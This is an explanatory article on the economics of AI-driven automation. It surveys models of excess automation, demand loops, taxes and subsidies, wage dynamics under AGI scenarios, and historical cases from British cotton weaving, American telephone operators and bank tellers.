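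Relaxing the assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector changes little. If the owners of the seven firms spent half their profits there, the firms would automate 61% of their tasks instead of 65%. Most of an owner's extra spending would go to rival firms, which also lose most of the spending that a dismissed worker cuts.

### Taxes and transfers

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate. It would raise every profit figure in the table equally, so automating 70% of tasks would still be each firm's best choice. A proportional tax on profits wouldn't change that choice either, because the level of automation that maximizes a firm's profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. Sharing profits with workers would help slightly. If the seven firms gave their workers all their profits, they would automate 61% of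 tasks. No firm would do this voluntarily, because each dollar it shared would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

Retraining raises η. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their old pay instead of 30%, the gap among many firms would fall from 35 points to 20. At full recovery the gap would close, and if workers moved into better-paid jobs, each layoff would add to spending and firms would automate too little. The paper's conclusion that retraining only narrows the gap therefore depends on how much displaced workers go on to earn. The paper cites research showing that workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

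A voluntary agreement would have to include nearly every firm. If half the firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks while the rest stayed at 70%. Each member would gain by breaking the agreement, and the others could not easily see how much it had automated. The authors add that firms could not effectively punish a cheat later, because automation is hard to reverse. Their model has only one round of decisions, so it cannot test that argument.

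Of the measures they examine, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. The tax equals the sales that automating the task takes from the firm's rivals. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In the example it is $35, which halves the firm's saving on each automated task and brings automation down to 35%. It raises an average of $12.25 per task, counting those not automated, and who gains depends on how the government uses the money.

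| Use of the tax revenue | Profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $0 | $51 |
| Tax, and the government keeps the money | −$6.13 | $75.50 |
| Tax, and firms get the money back | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| Tax, and displaced workers get the money | $0 | $87.75 |

In the last row, workers spend half of what they receive on the sector's product, which brings firms back to breaking even. A tax would therefore cost owners nothing if the money went to displaced workers, but they would oppose one that only added to government revenue.

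Collecting the tax would be harder than calculating it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that payroll records and AI purchases could show how much a firm has automated, but a start-up that never employed anyone has no former jobs to count. They also warn that a country acting alone might push automation abroad.

### Excess automation without a spiral

Some press reports presented *The AI Layoff Trap* as a forecast of collapse. The London Economic described an accelerating version of the displacement loop and called the paper peer-reviewed, though the economics index IDEAS lists it as a working paper. Raw Story took its headline, *Economist flags 'hard proof' of imminent economic collapse*, from the economist Chris Blattman, who saw the paper as evidence of an approaching disaster.

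The model contains no such displacement loop, because all firms decide once, at the same time, and the amount customers spend doesn't affect their choice. If buyers from elsewhere halved their spending, every firm would still automate 70% of its tasks. Layoffs reduce spending and profits, but lower profits don't lead to more layoffs. In the versions where the results of automation do affect firms' decisions, they limit automation. Lower wages reduce the saving from automating, lower profits keep out new firms, and when AI raises output, weaker spending makes extra market share worth less.

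Spending in the model cannot reach zero, because some buyers always come from outside the sector, although the paper's introduction warns that firms could "automate their way to boundless productivity and zero demand". The university's press release describes the model more cautiously, as "a mechanism, not a verdict" on the feared death spiral. The authors say the sign to look for is falling profits during mass layoffs in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. They don't think layoffs have yet been large enough for such a test.

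### How much of the loss is waste

In the basic model, buyers gain part of what workers and owners lose from excess automation, because output never changes and buyers get the same goods for less when spending falls. As automation rises from 35% to 70%, workers lose $24.50 per task and owners lose $6.13, while the price falls by $12.25. Buyers' savings therefore make up 40% of the combined loss. The other 60% is waste, because firms pay for AI and its integration to do work that people without comparable jobs could have done. The paper calls the whole loss a deadweight loss, meaning that nobody gains it, but the term fits only the wasted 60%.

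The size of the effect also depends on what "sector" means. Workers might plausibly spend half their income on consumer goods in general, but not on their own industry's products. If they spent 2% there, the gap would be 1.4 points. If the sector is the whole consumer economy, the gap could be large, but then a monopolist in one industry would have little reason for restraint, because its former workers spend most of their money elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the most excess automation in fragmented industries rather than at dominant firms, but that prediction works only if a sector is a single industry, in which case the effect is tiny.

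### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025, Review of Economic Studies) gives a different reason for excess automation. In its model, displaced workers take time to move to new jobs and cannot borrow enough to maintain their spending in the meantime. Suppose a claims clerk needs two years to find comparable work and no bank will lend to her against her future pay, so she has to cut her spending sharply. Losing a year's wages then hurts her far more than the same sum benefits the firm, but the firm ignores this difference when it decides whether to automate.

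This cost does not depend on rivals, so a monopolist would also automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that the externality they describe disappears under monopoly, but that when firms compete, it would justify less automation even if the government cared only about profits.

Both problems could exist at once, but they need different remedies. Loans or insurance for people between jobs would directly address the problem in Beraja and Zorzi's model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim that the problem in their model would remain even if everyone could borrow freely. Their model cannot show this, because it has no borrowing and assumes that workers spend a fixed share of their current income. If the clerk could borrow against her future wages, she would cut her spending less, and her former employer's rivals would lose fewer sales.

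### A model in which layoffs do spread

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, built a model in which falling demand leads to more automation. Firms that provide local services, such as law offices and design studios, either keep a full team of people who work with AI or let AI replace part of the team. A full team earns the firm more from each extra customer, because people can adapt the service and check the work. But the firm has to pay them even when customers are scarce, whereas it buys AI only as orders arrive.

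Suppose each firm's team costs $100 and AI could replace 55% of it. While all firms keep their teams, the local market is worth $150 to each firm, including $50 from the teams' own spending. Suppose also that a full team earns its firm an extra 40 cents per dollar of that market. The team then brings in $60, more than the $55 AI would save. But if every other firm automates, payrolls fall to $45 and the market shrinks to $122.50. The full team now brings in only $49, less than the $55 saving, so the last firm automates too.

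Either situation can therefore sustain itself. On these figures, the tipping point comes when about 55% of firms still have full teams. Below that share, each firm that automates gives the others more reason to follow. Better AI can raise the tipping point above the current share of firms with full teams, and layoffs then continue even if the AI stops improving. A firm might also automate early if it believed that others were about to.

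The example holds wages fixed. When Banerjee and Wang let wages fall as firms automate, fewer cases have two stable outcomes, but some remain. In their illustrative calculation, firms keep full teams if AI needs a lot of human help and replace people if it is very autonomous, whatever other firms do. The outcome depends on other firms only between those extremes. Banerjee and Wang treat *The AI Layoff Trap* as describing the case where automation is profitable regardless of what others do.

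If automation is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, a tax has to stay in place for as long as that remains true. If firms would keep their teams provided that others did, temporary support could move the whole market back, although Banerjee and Wang would combine it with a tax or subsidy. Their result also requires people to earn more than AI from each extra customer, and their model covers a local market, in which owners and distant AI suppliers spend their extra income elsewhere.

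### The same externality with interest rates

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) puts the demand externality into a model of a whole economy, where owners can invest what they do not consume. Workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners value holding wealth for its own sake. If the central bank does not react, automation causes a slump. Workers consume less, and firms that expect weak sales also invest less, so owners' extra savings don't make up for the lost demand.

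If the central bank instead sets interest rates so that everyone stays employed, the same automation causes a boom. Investment rises first, as firms install the new technology. Workers' consumption rises later, because their smaller share of a much larger output is worth more than what they had before. The demand externality still exists, but monetary policy offsets its effect on total spending.

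Automation creates two difficulties for the central bank. At first, firms want fewer workers, so keeping everyone employed requires pay to fall relative to prices. Because dollar wages are slow to fall, prices have to rise instead, and the bank must accept some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers could push the economy into a liquidity trap. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump.

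They propose employment subsidies or payroll tax cuts, which lower the cost of keeping workers and support their incomes. A subsidy would also affect the decision to automate, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to tax. In their model, paying firms $35 for every task that a person does would reduce the saving from automation by the same amount as the $35 tax. The government would not have to identify automated tasks, but it would have to fund the subsidy.

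## Wages and new tasks as brakes in long-run models

Most models of excess automation cover a single round of decisions with a fixed set of jobs. Over decades, wages adjust, people save and build more machines, and firms create new kinds of work. Economists disagree about whether these slower responses would stabilise an economy with very capable AI. The answer also depends on whether stability refers to output, wages or the labour share, because output can grow steadily while wages fall, and wages can rise while the labour share shrinks towards zero.

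### Cheaper workers and new kinds of work

The standard account of wages and new tasks as brakes comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). The paper adds researchers to the task model, and they can either automate a task that people do now or create a new task that people do better than machines. Each round of automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which weakens the incentive to automate the next task and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks for people.

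Suppose a task costs $10 when a worker does it and $8 when AI does it. Firms give it to AI, and the displaced workers compete for other jobs, which pushes wages down. If a worker will now do the task for $7, the lower pay protects the job, but only until the price of AI falls by more than 12.5%, to below $7. At $5.60, 30% below its original price, AI is again 20% cheaper than the worker. If the price kept falling by 30% a year, wages would have to fall just as fast to stop AI's advantage from growing.

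New tasks can help workers more. For example, customers might be willing to pay $9 for a service that only people can provide. No firm offers it while a worker costs $10, but if the wage falls to $7 the service becomes profitable, and hiring pushes the wage back towards $9. AI, at $8, is then cheaper than a worker and takes over the old task after all. The workers still have jobs, but they earn 10% less than they did at first. This brake can keep working even as the price of AI continues to fall, as long as people remain better at the new work.

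In growing economies, either response can begin without wages falling. Acemoglu and Restrepo write in their research brief on the paper that automation triggers a response when it raises productivity more than wages, making labour cheap relative to what the economy produces. But they add that there is "no guarantee" that the response is strong enough.

The economy in the model is stable when automation and the invention of new tasks for people keep pace with each other. For example, people might do 60 of 100 tasks. If machines take over three of people's tasks each year, and three new tasks for people replace three old ones that machines used to do, people still do 60. If machines took over five a year instead, people would do 58 tasks after one year and 56 after two. Labour would become relatively cheaper, so some researchers would switch from automation to new tasks until the two rates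 matched again. Economists call the result a balanced growth path, on which output and wages grow steadily and the labour share stays level.

The balance fails if, in the long run, machines are cheap enough to use relative to wages. Machines would then take over new tasks so soon that inventing them would hardly be profitable. Researchers would concentrate on automation, and machines would eventually do everything. If every job had an AI agent as cheap as the $200-a-month one in the Citrini memo, machines would probably be cheap enough for this to happen.

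AI also calls into question the assumption that people start out better than machines at new tasks. Engineers had to redesign a loom before it could do a new job, so people could earn a living from the work in the meantime. An AI system that follows written instructions might do many new office tasks as soon as someone thinks of them. Even where the assumption holds, stability means only that the economy returns to its long-run path after a burst of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that when workers have different skills, inequality rises during the adjustment that follows faster automation or faster creation of new tasks.

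### When the young cannot save

Falling wages stabilise the economy in that model, but they destabilise it in a model from 2015. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues found that, under some conditions, smart machines could leave people unable to buy what the machines produce. Their model has overlapping generations. Young people work and save part of their pay, then live on their savings when they are old. Those savings fund the machines and buildings that the next generation works with. If robots reduce the pay of the young, the next generation has less capital to work with.

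Suppose young workers earn 100 and save 30, and a 10% fall in capital lowers pay by about 3%. If robots cut young workers' pay to 70, they save only 21, and the next generation has 30% less capital.

| Generation | Pay | Savings left for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 100 | 30 |
| First with robots | 70 | 21 |
| Second | 63 | 19 |
| Third | 61 | 18 |
| Eventually | 60 | 18 |

This reinforcing loop has a strength of 0.3, so it settles, but it makes the damage a third larger than the robots caused at first. Each round takes a working lifetime. *Robots Are Us* (2019, revised version) describes the result as "today's supply reduces tomorrow's demand".

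In the Citrini scenario, the owners who gain from AI spend too little. In *Robots Are Us*, the people who gain are old and spend the money, which leaves too little to invest and shrinks the economy. The same dollar of AI profit can't cause both problems. *Robots Are Us* probably overstates the loss of capital, because companies reinvest part of their profits and rich people leave money to their children, both of which support investment when wages fall.

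In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda found that better robots could lead to fewer robots. After a generation, total output and robot output could both be lower, and every later generation could be worse off. In *Robots* (2015), they used a related model and found that such losses are more likely when the saving rate is low, when customers readily switch from things only people can make to things robots can make, and when workers depend heavily on traditional capital, such as buildings and tools, which becomes scarcer when savings fall.

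In some versions of these models, small improvements in robots do lasting harm but large ones help. A slightly better robot can take a job without adding much output, while a far better one can raise output enough to make up for the lost wages. Partial automation could therefore leave later generations worse off than a complete breakthrough would.

The remedy in these models is to move income from older to younger generations. In the invented example, taxing retired robot owners to restore young people's income to 100 would also restore their saving to 30. Benzell and colleagues warn that blunter policies, such as requiring companies to open-source their technology, can make matters worse.

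### Automation against saving

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. It drops the assumption that savers are young workers. Instead, a single typical household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it can keep saving out of profits after wages collapse. The model can therefore be used to study whether the economy could build machines fast enough to keep labour valuable.

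Korinek and Suh also remove the new-task effect. They break work into very small mental steps and argue that new jobs only combine old steps in new ways. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. Once AI can do every step, it can do every new job too. Before then, new jobs could still help workers by using the hard steps more than old jobs did, but the model leaves this out because its mix of steps never changes.

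Steps differ in how much compute a machine needs to perform them, and progress in computing gradually lets machines perform harder ones. The model treats steps as complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. Wages therefore depend on how thinly the economy spreads its machines across steps compared with its people.

In one illustration, an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. When machines can do 80% of the steps, each of those steps has 12.5 units of capital and each remaining step has 5 units of labour, so people are scarce and well paid. At 91%, each step has 11 units of either capital or labour, and an extra person is worth no more than an extra machine. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of the steps, then drop by about 85%.

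More capital delays that point. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, it would come at 99%. Capital grows because people save and invest part of their income, and automation encourages saving by raising the return on machines. Wages therefore rise in the long run only if saving adds machines fast enough.

Korinek and Suh derive formulas for long-run growth when some steps always remain too hard for machines. The table shows the results for the values they use in their simulations, with households saving 56% of output.

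| Remaining human steps that machines take over each year | Output growth per year | Wage growth per year | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | settles at 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | settles at 29% |
| 8% | 16% | 16% | settles at 7% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | tends to zero |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | tends to zero |
| 20% | 18% | none, after falling to the return on a machine | tends to zero |

At low speeds, faster automation is good for wages even though it reduces labour's share. Above 9% a year, it slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse although some human work always remains. (For speeds between 9% and 18%, the March 2024 version of the paper gives a labour share that tends to one. Its own formulas imply zero, because wages grow more slowly than output.)

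The thresholds depend heavily on saving. If households saved 30% of output instead of 56%, the capital stock could grow by only 5% a year in the long run, and wages would collapse once machines took over more than 5% of the remaining steps each year. Few economies have ever saved more than half of their output, so the 18% threshold probably overstates how fast automation can proceed before wages collapse.

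Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, also found that wages and the labour share can move separately. He built a different task model and simulated it with many combinations of parameter values. The labour share depended mostly on capital per worker, while wages rose with the economy's stock of knowledge. A government could therefore influence one without changing the other much.

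### Five simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation and repeated the slowest one with a raw material in fixed supply. The two AGI scenarios use AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of remaining steps a year | grows about 2% a year | grow at a similar pace |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | eventually grows 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
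| Machines can do everything within 5 years | reaches rapid growth sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress on hard steps | keeps growing | collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |
| 1% a year, with a raw material in fixed supply | eventually stops growing | peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on a machine by year 25 |

With the chosen parameter values, the wage falls by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. In the two AGI scenarios it stays there while output grows without limit. The typical household still gets richer because it owns the machines. A household with only wage income would be permanently poorer, even though the economy grows 18% a year.

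The burst scenario is the clearest case of a natural brake that restores wages. Automation slows once the easy steps are done, while saving keeps adding capital, so labour eventually becomes scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same scenarios, adds that wages can fall when automation is too fast "even if full automation is never reached". In the simulation, wages recover without new policy, but this takes most of a decade, and a worker in her fifties might retire first.

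The raw-material scenario shows that a brake on growth can hurt workers. People can build more chips and power stations, but they cannot make more land or minerals. If output depends on these, each additional machine adds less output, and people eventually stop adding to the capital stock. Automation continues and overtakes capital, no matter how many hard steps remain. Wages then end at 0.14, compared with 0.5 in the AGI scenarios. A shortage of minerals would therefore restrain a runaway investment loop, but it would also end the capital growth that had been holding wages up.

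People could also choose to keep some work for humans. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that with enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything. Slowing automation, a second deliberate brake, would also help workers, but the economy would give up a larger share of its potential output every year. If AI also did the research that raises productivity, wages could rise along with all other incomes.

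### Compute as a ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all useful work if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He concludes that nobody's pay could then stay above the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

Suppose an AI system needs 500 units of compute to do what a nurse does in an hour, and each unit can produce goods or services worth 10 cents. An hour of the nurse's work then saves $50 of compute, so an employer would pay her at most $50 an hour. If the economy builds ten times as many chips, output rises about tenfold, but each unit of compute still produces 10 cents' worth, so the limit on her pay stays at $50. Employers have a reason to hire her as long as her work saves any compute.

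If engineers find a way to do nursing, and only nursing, with 50 units of compute, the ceiling falls and the nurse's pay drops to about $5. If they instead make AI ten times as efficient at everything, each unit of compute also produces ten times as much, so her pay doesn't change. Workers are therefore most at risk when AI improves faster at their own job than at others.

As machines supply more compute, the labour share tends to zero even if nobody's pay falls. If all the work people can do equals 100 units of compute, workers receive at most half of income when machines supply another 100 units, 10% when they supply 900, and 1% when they supply 9,900.

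Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, all computers together match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match 8 billion. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and, by his figures, has grown roughly a thousandfold again since. At those rates, matching every brain would take about 30 to 60 years. That is only a rough guide, since an AI system might need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same work.

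Restrepo argues that comparative advantage, a common reason for expecting people to keep well-paid work, fails to protect them when one trading partner grows without limit. Under comparative advantage, two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, so people would specialise in whatever they do least badly. If AI did all the farming and people did all the nursing, food would become abundant while nursing hours stayed the same. Nursing would become so expensive that hospitals would use AI for it too. Human nurses could keep working beside the AI, but they would earn only what the compute they saved would cost.

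The argument applies only to what Restrepo calls bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to grow. His examples include producing energy and feeding people. Other work, perhaps hospitality or live music, may stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it. That work wouldn't pay better, though. Firms leave it to people because people do it for less than the compute would cost.

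In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. The definition separates what AI can do from what is worth doing with it, and scarce compute limits what is worth doing.

Restrepo's most optimistic result is that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and went on producing as people did earlier. They would earn what they earned before AGI. If the AI economy paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources as well as possible.

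This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's result, in which wages fall by almost two-thirds, but the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, and his workers need nothing but their skills. Korinek and Suh's workers start at a wage of 1.4 because earlier automation and a large capital stock have already raised their pay. AGI removes only that gain, so wages fall to 0.5, exactly what a person working without any machines earns in their model.

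Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if output also needs other scarce resources. People in the zone without AI would need land and energy, and data centres could outbid them. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, which helps workers who own land but not those who rent. His result also applies only to the total, so some occupations could lose while others gain.

The path to this long run depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by AI's abilities. If compute is scarce, AI takes over each kind of work only when enough chips are available, and total wages rise throughout. A translator who loses one kind of text gradually moves to others, and her pay dips and recovers. If compute is plentiful but AI's abilities are limited, firms automate each task as soon as AI learns it, and pay jumps up or down. Workers whose skills AI still lacks can earn very high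 wages, but when AI learns the last of the translator's tasks, her pay suddenly drops to the price of the compute that can do her work.

### Falling wages and falling sales

The long-run models assume that everyone who wants to work finds a job at the going wage. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, pay collapses after about three years and nobody becomes unemployed. Real wages rarely adjust so fast. If pay could fall by no more than 5% a year, a drop from 1.4 to 0.5 would take about 20 years. During that time, workers would cost more than the machines that could replace them, and the economy would have mass unemployment instead of the rapid fall in pay that the model shows.

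In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of weak demand, wage cuts reduce excess automation but do not eliminate it. The model leaves out new tasks and the growth of capital, which raise wages again in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and in Korinek and Suh's burst scenario. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that new tasks may eventually replace the lost ones, but they worry about the loss of spending before that happens.

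The two kinds of response also work at different speeds. Households that lose income cut their spending within months, but capital takes years to catch up with automation, and the effect of lower saving takes a generation. A deep slump could also delay the recovery, because firms that cannot sell their output have little reason to build new machines. In the burst scenario, wages recover around year 9 only because investment continues throughout. If weak sales cut investment in the first years, wages would stay low for longer because people would remain abundant relative to machines.

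## What happened to work in four earlier waves of automation

A long-run model can show that wages recover after automation but leave open how long that takes and whether the people who lost their work benefit. Economists have studied both questions in the history of cotton workers, telephone operators, bank tellers and farmers.

### British cotton, about 1780 to 1850

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinners in the early 1700s needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules needed only 300.

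Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which increased demand for weavers, who still worked at home on handlooms. Weavers became scarce and well paid, and many former spinners took up the work because it was easy to learn. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but they soon stopped because the growing trade gave work to the people the machines replaced. For about twenty years, automating spinning raised pay in weaving, the next step of production.

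The weavers' prosperity ended around 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson use wage and employment series that historians compiled from nineteenth-century records. Wages are in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | Handloom weavers | Their weekly earnings | Factory workers | Their weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 90,000 | 121 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 126,000 | 124 pence |

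The number of cotton workers rose by a third, but their combined weekly pay fell by more than a quarter, from about £229,000 to £164,000. Job counts alone would not show this loss. (Acemoglu and Johnson's text gives 336,000 workers for 1820, but the figures for each group add up to 366,000.) A parliamentary committee estimated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of basic food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

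The power loom, a factory machine, can't fully explain the fall in handloom weavers' pay, though Acemoglu and Johnson blame it. Piece rates began to fall soon after 1800, when hardly anyone used power looms, and Britain still had only 2,400 of them in 1813. Crowding probably caused much of the early fall, because people kept entering the trade as pay dropped. Those already in it worked longer hours to make up for lower rates, which added to the supply of cloth. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, says the power loom did its decisive damage after 1820. By the mid-1820s it worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom.

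Weavers had few other jobs to turn to. Some refused factory discipline, but until the 1820s there were also too few factories to employ them. In the early 1830s, 200,000 to 250,000 people still wove by hand. Their low pay presumably gave employers less reason to adopt power looms, so the wage brake did slow automation, but the jobs it saved barely fed a family.

### Why cheaper cloth created jobs, and then stopped

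Cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. Cotton made up 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s and 42% thirty years later. Foreign customers bought so much of it that the weavers' lost spending mattered little to the mills, so the displacement loop was weak in this industry.

The most careful estimates of how buyers responded to falling prices come from American mills. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen 2018) starts from the different uses people have for cloth. When cloth is expensive, they buy only the clothes they need most. As the price falls, they buy more clothes, then curtains, and eventually they have nearly all the cloth they want. The price elasticity of demand is therefore high at first and low later.

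In competitive markets, a one per cent rise in output per worker lowers the price by about one per cent. If the elasticity of demand is two, sales then rise by about two per cent, and the industry needs about one per cent more workers. If the elasticity is below one, sales rise by less than output per worker, and the industry needs fewer workers. Subtracting one from Bessen's elasticities therefore gives the approximate percentage change in jobs for each one per cent rise in output per worker.

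| Industry | Year | Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs when output per worker rises 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.13% |
| Cotton | 1995 | 0.02 | −0.98% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.49% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.84% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.77% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.85% |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose almost 30-fold, but cloth consumption rose 100-fold, so employment grew. Similar progress later destroyed jobs. The number of production workers in the industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of that loss. Bessen's demand curve fits the sales data very closely, but he fitted it to those data, so this is weak evidence that it could have predicted them. The curve also ignores rising incomes, which increased demand.

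### Did wages lag behind output?

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living, for Britain as a whole. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

Allen explains the change with a growth model in which only owners of property save. New inventions could raise output only if the country also built more mills, and more houses and streets for the people who moved to work in them. Capital and labour could hardly replace each other, so capital became scarce, and its annual return rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners invested part of their extra profits. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the inventions, and wages began to rise with productivity.

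High profits therefore financed the investment that ended the pause. Wages recover through the same mechanism in Korinek and Suh's burst scenario, but in about nine years, compared with about forty in Britain. Population growth partly explains Britain's slower recovery, because each new worker needed a home and tools. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause almost vanished. Most rich countries now have workforces that grow slowly or shrink, which should make a similar pause shorter.

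Historians dispute how large the pause in wage growth was. Charles Feinstein compiled the main wage series, and Allen corrected its price index. Crafts (2020) re-examined the figures using newer output data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Gregory Clark, and more recently Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, found much faster wage growth.

| Growth in Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
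|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

Depending on which wage and output estimates are compared, wages grew either 34 percentage points less than output or 8 points more. Allen argues that Clark's price index is the worse one, and that even Clark's figures show a pause. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two highest wage estimates, but he still concludes that the gap was smaller than Allen thought.

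His second objection concerns the labour share. Workers spent much of their pay on food, while British factories made cloth, which was getting cheaper. Comparing wages with the cost of living shows what workers could buy, but measuring their share of output requires comparing wages with the prices of everything the country produced. By this measure, labour's share rises slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44%. Profits still gained, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

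Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of fast automation shrinking labour's share "must look elsewhere". Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so there was little growth to share. If he is right, we can learn little from the British case about how rapid automation would affect an entire economy. It is still evidence of what automation can do to one trade, because nobody in this debate denies that the handloom weavers' wages collapsed.

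*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) describes average real wages as flat from 1770 to 1840 and finds the same pattern in Britain and the United States after 1970. According to Lichtenberg, Allen told a Financial Times columnist that this newer pause began in the early 1970s. If so, it has lasted about half a century, and whatever ended the first pause has not yet ended this one.

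Acemoglu and Johnson offer a political reason for the first pause. Workers could not legally bargain together, and fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. On this view, investment made higher wages possible, but workers also needed enough power to claim them.

### American telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. The work grew faster than the network, because every new subscriber could call everyone who already had a telephone. AT&T began advising its local companies to install mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves. By 1940 these switches served over half of the network.

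Cities switched to telephone dialling one by one over twenty years, but within most cities all subscribers switched at once, so researchers can date each city's loss of operators' jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, using complete census records to compare the 261 that had switched by 1940 with similar cities that had not.

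After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had employed only about 2% of working women that age, but because operators came and went quickly, the lost openings might have given a first job to as many as 10% to 15% of the young women in the largest age groups.

The existing operators were harder to trace, because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross found them through a genealogy website and compared them with women in other jobs in the same city and with operators in cities that had not switched. Ten years later, the displaced operators were less likely to be operators or to have any job, and those who still worked were more likely to be in worse-paid occupations. Some moved to other jobs in the telephone industry, while older women in particular tended to stop working. Many women left work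 as they grew older anyway, so the measured effect understates the harm to those who had wanted a career.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better and were as likely to have a job as earlier groups. Many became typists and secretaries, for similar pay, and others took lower-paid work serving food. The limited wage data show no sign that pay had to fall to create these jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross note in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that people at the time feared the lost opportunities would never come back.

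Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for this recovery. Dial telephones raised productivity too little to have created the jobs, and young white American-born women, who made up almost all operators, did not simply push other groups out of office work. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The best remaining explanation is that employers found new work for young women who would otherwise have become operators, which is an example of the new-task effect.

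This offset was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those where the Depression had cut demand. That makes new tasks a less dependable way to stop the displacement loop, since they seem to arrive more slowly in a slump, when the loop would do its damage.

The study compares cities with each other, so it cannot detect an effect that reached all of them, such as a fall in national spending. The change was also spread over two decades, which made it easier for the young women to find other work. If AT&T had converted the entire country in 1930, they would all have needed office jobs at the same time, during a depression.

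### Bank tellers and cash machines

The number of bank tellers in the United States was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, even though banks installed automated teller machines (ATMs) widely in the 1980s and many people expected tellers to disappear. An article in Fortune (2026) reports this stability and uses the case as an analogy for AI. The evidence comes from Bessen, who pieced together the figures on machines and tellers from scattered records. Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, reports that he found a slight increase in tellers.

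The trade publication ATM Marketplace reports that the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. ATMs also changed the job, as tellers spent less time counting cash and more on customers whose needs a machine could not meet, such as small businesses.

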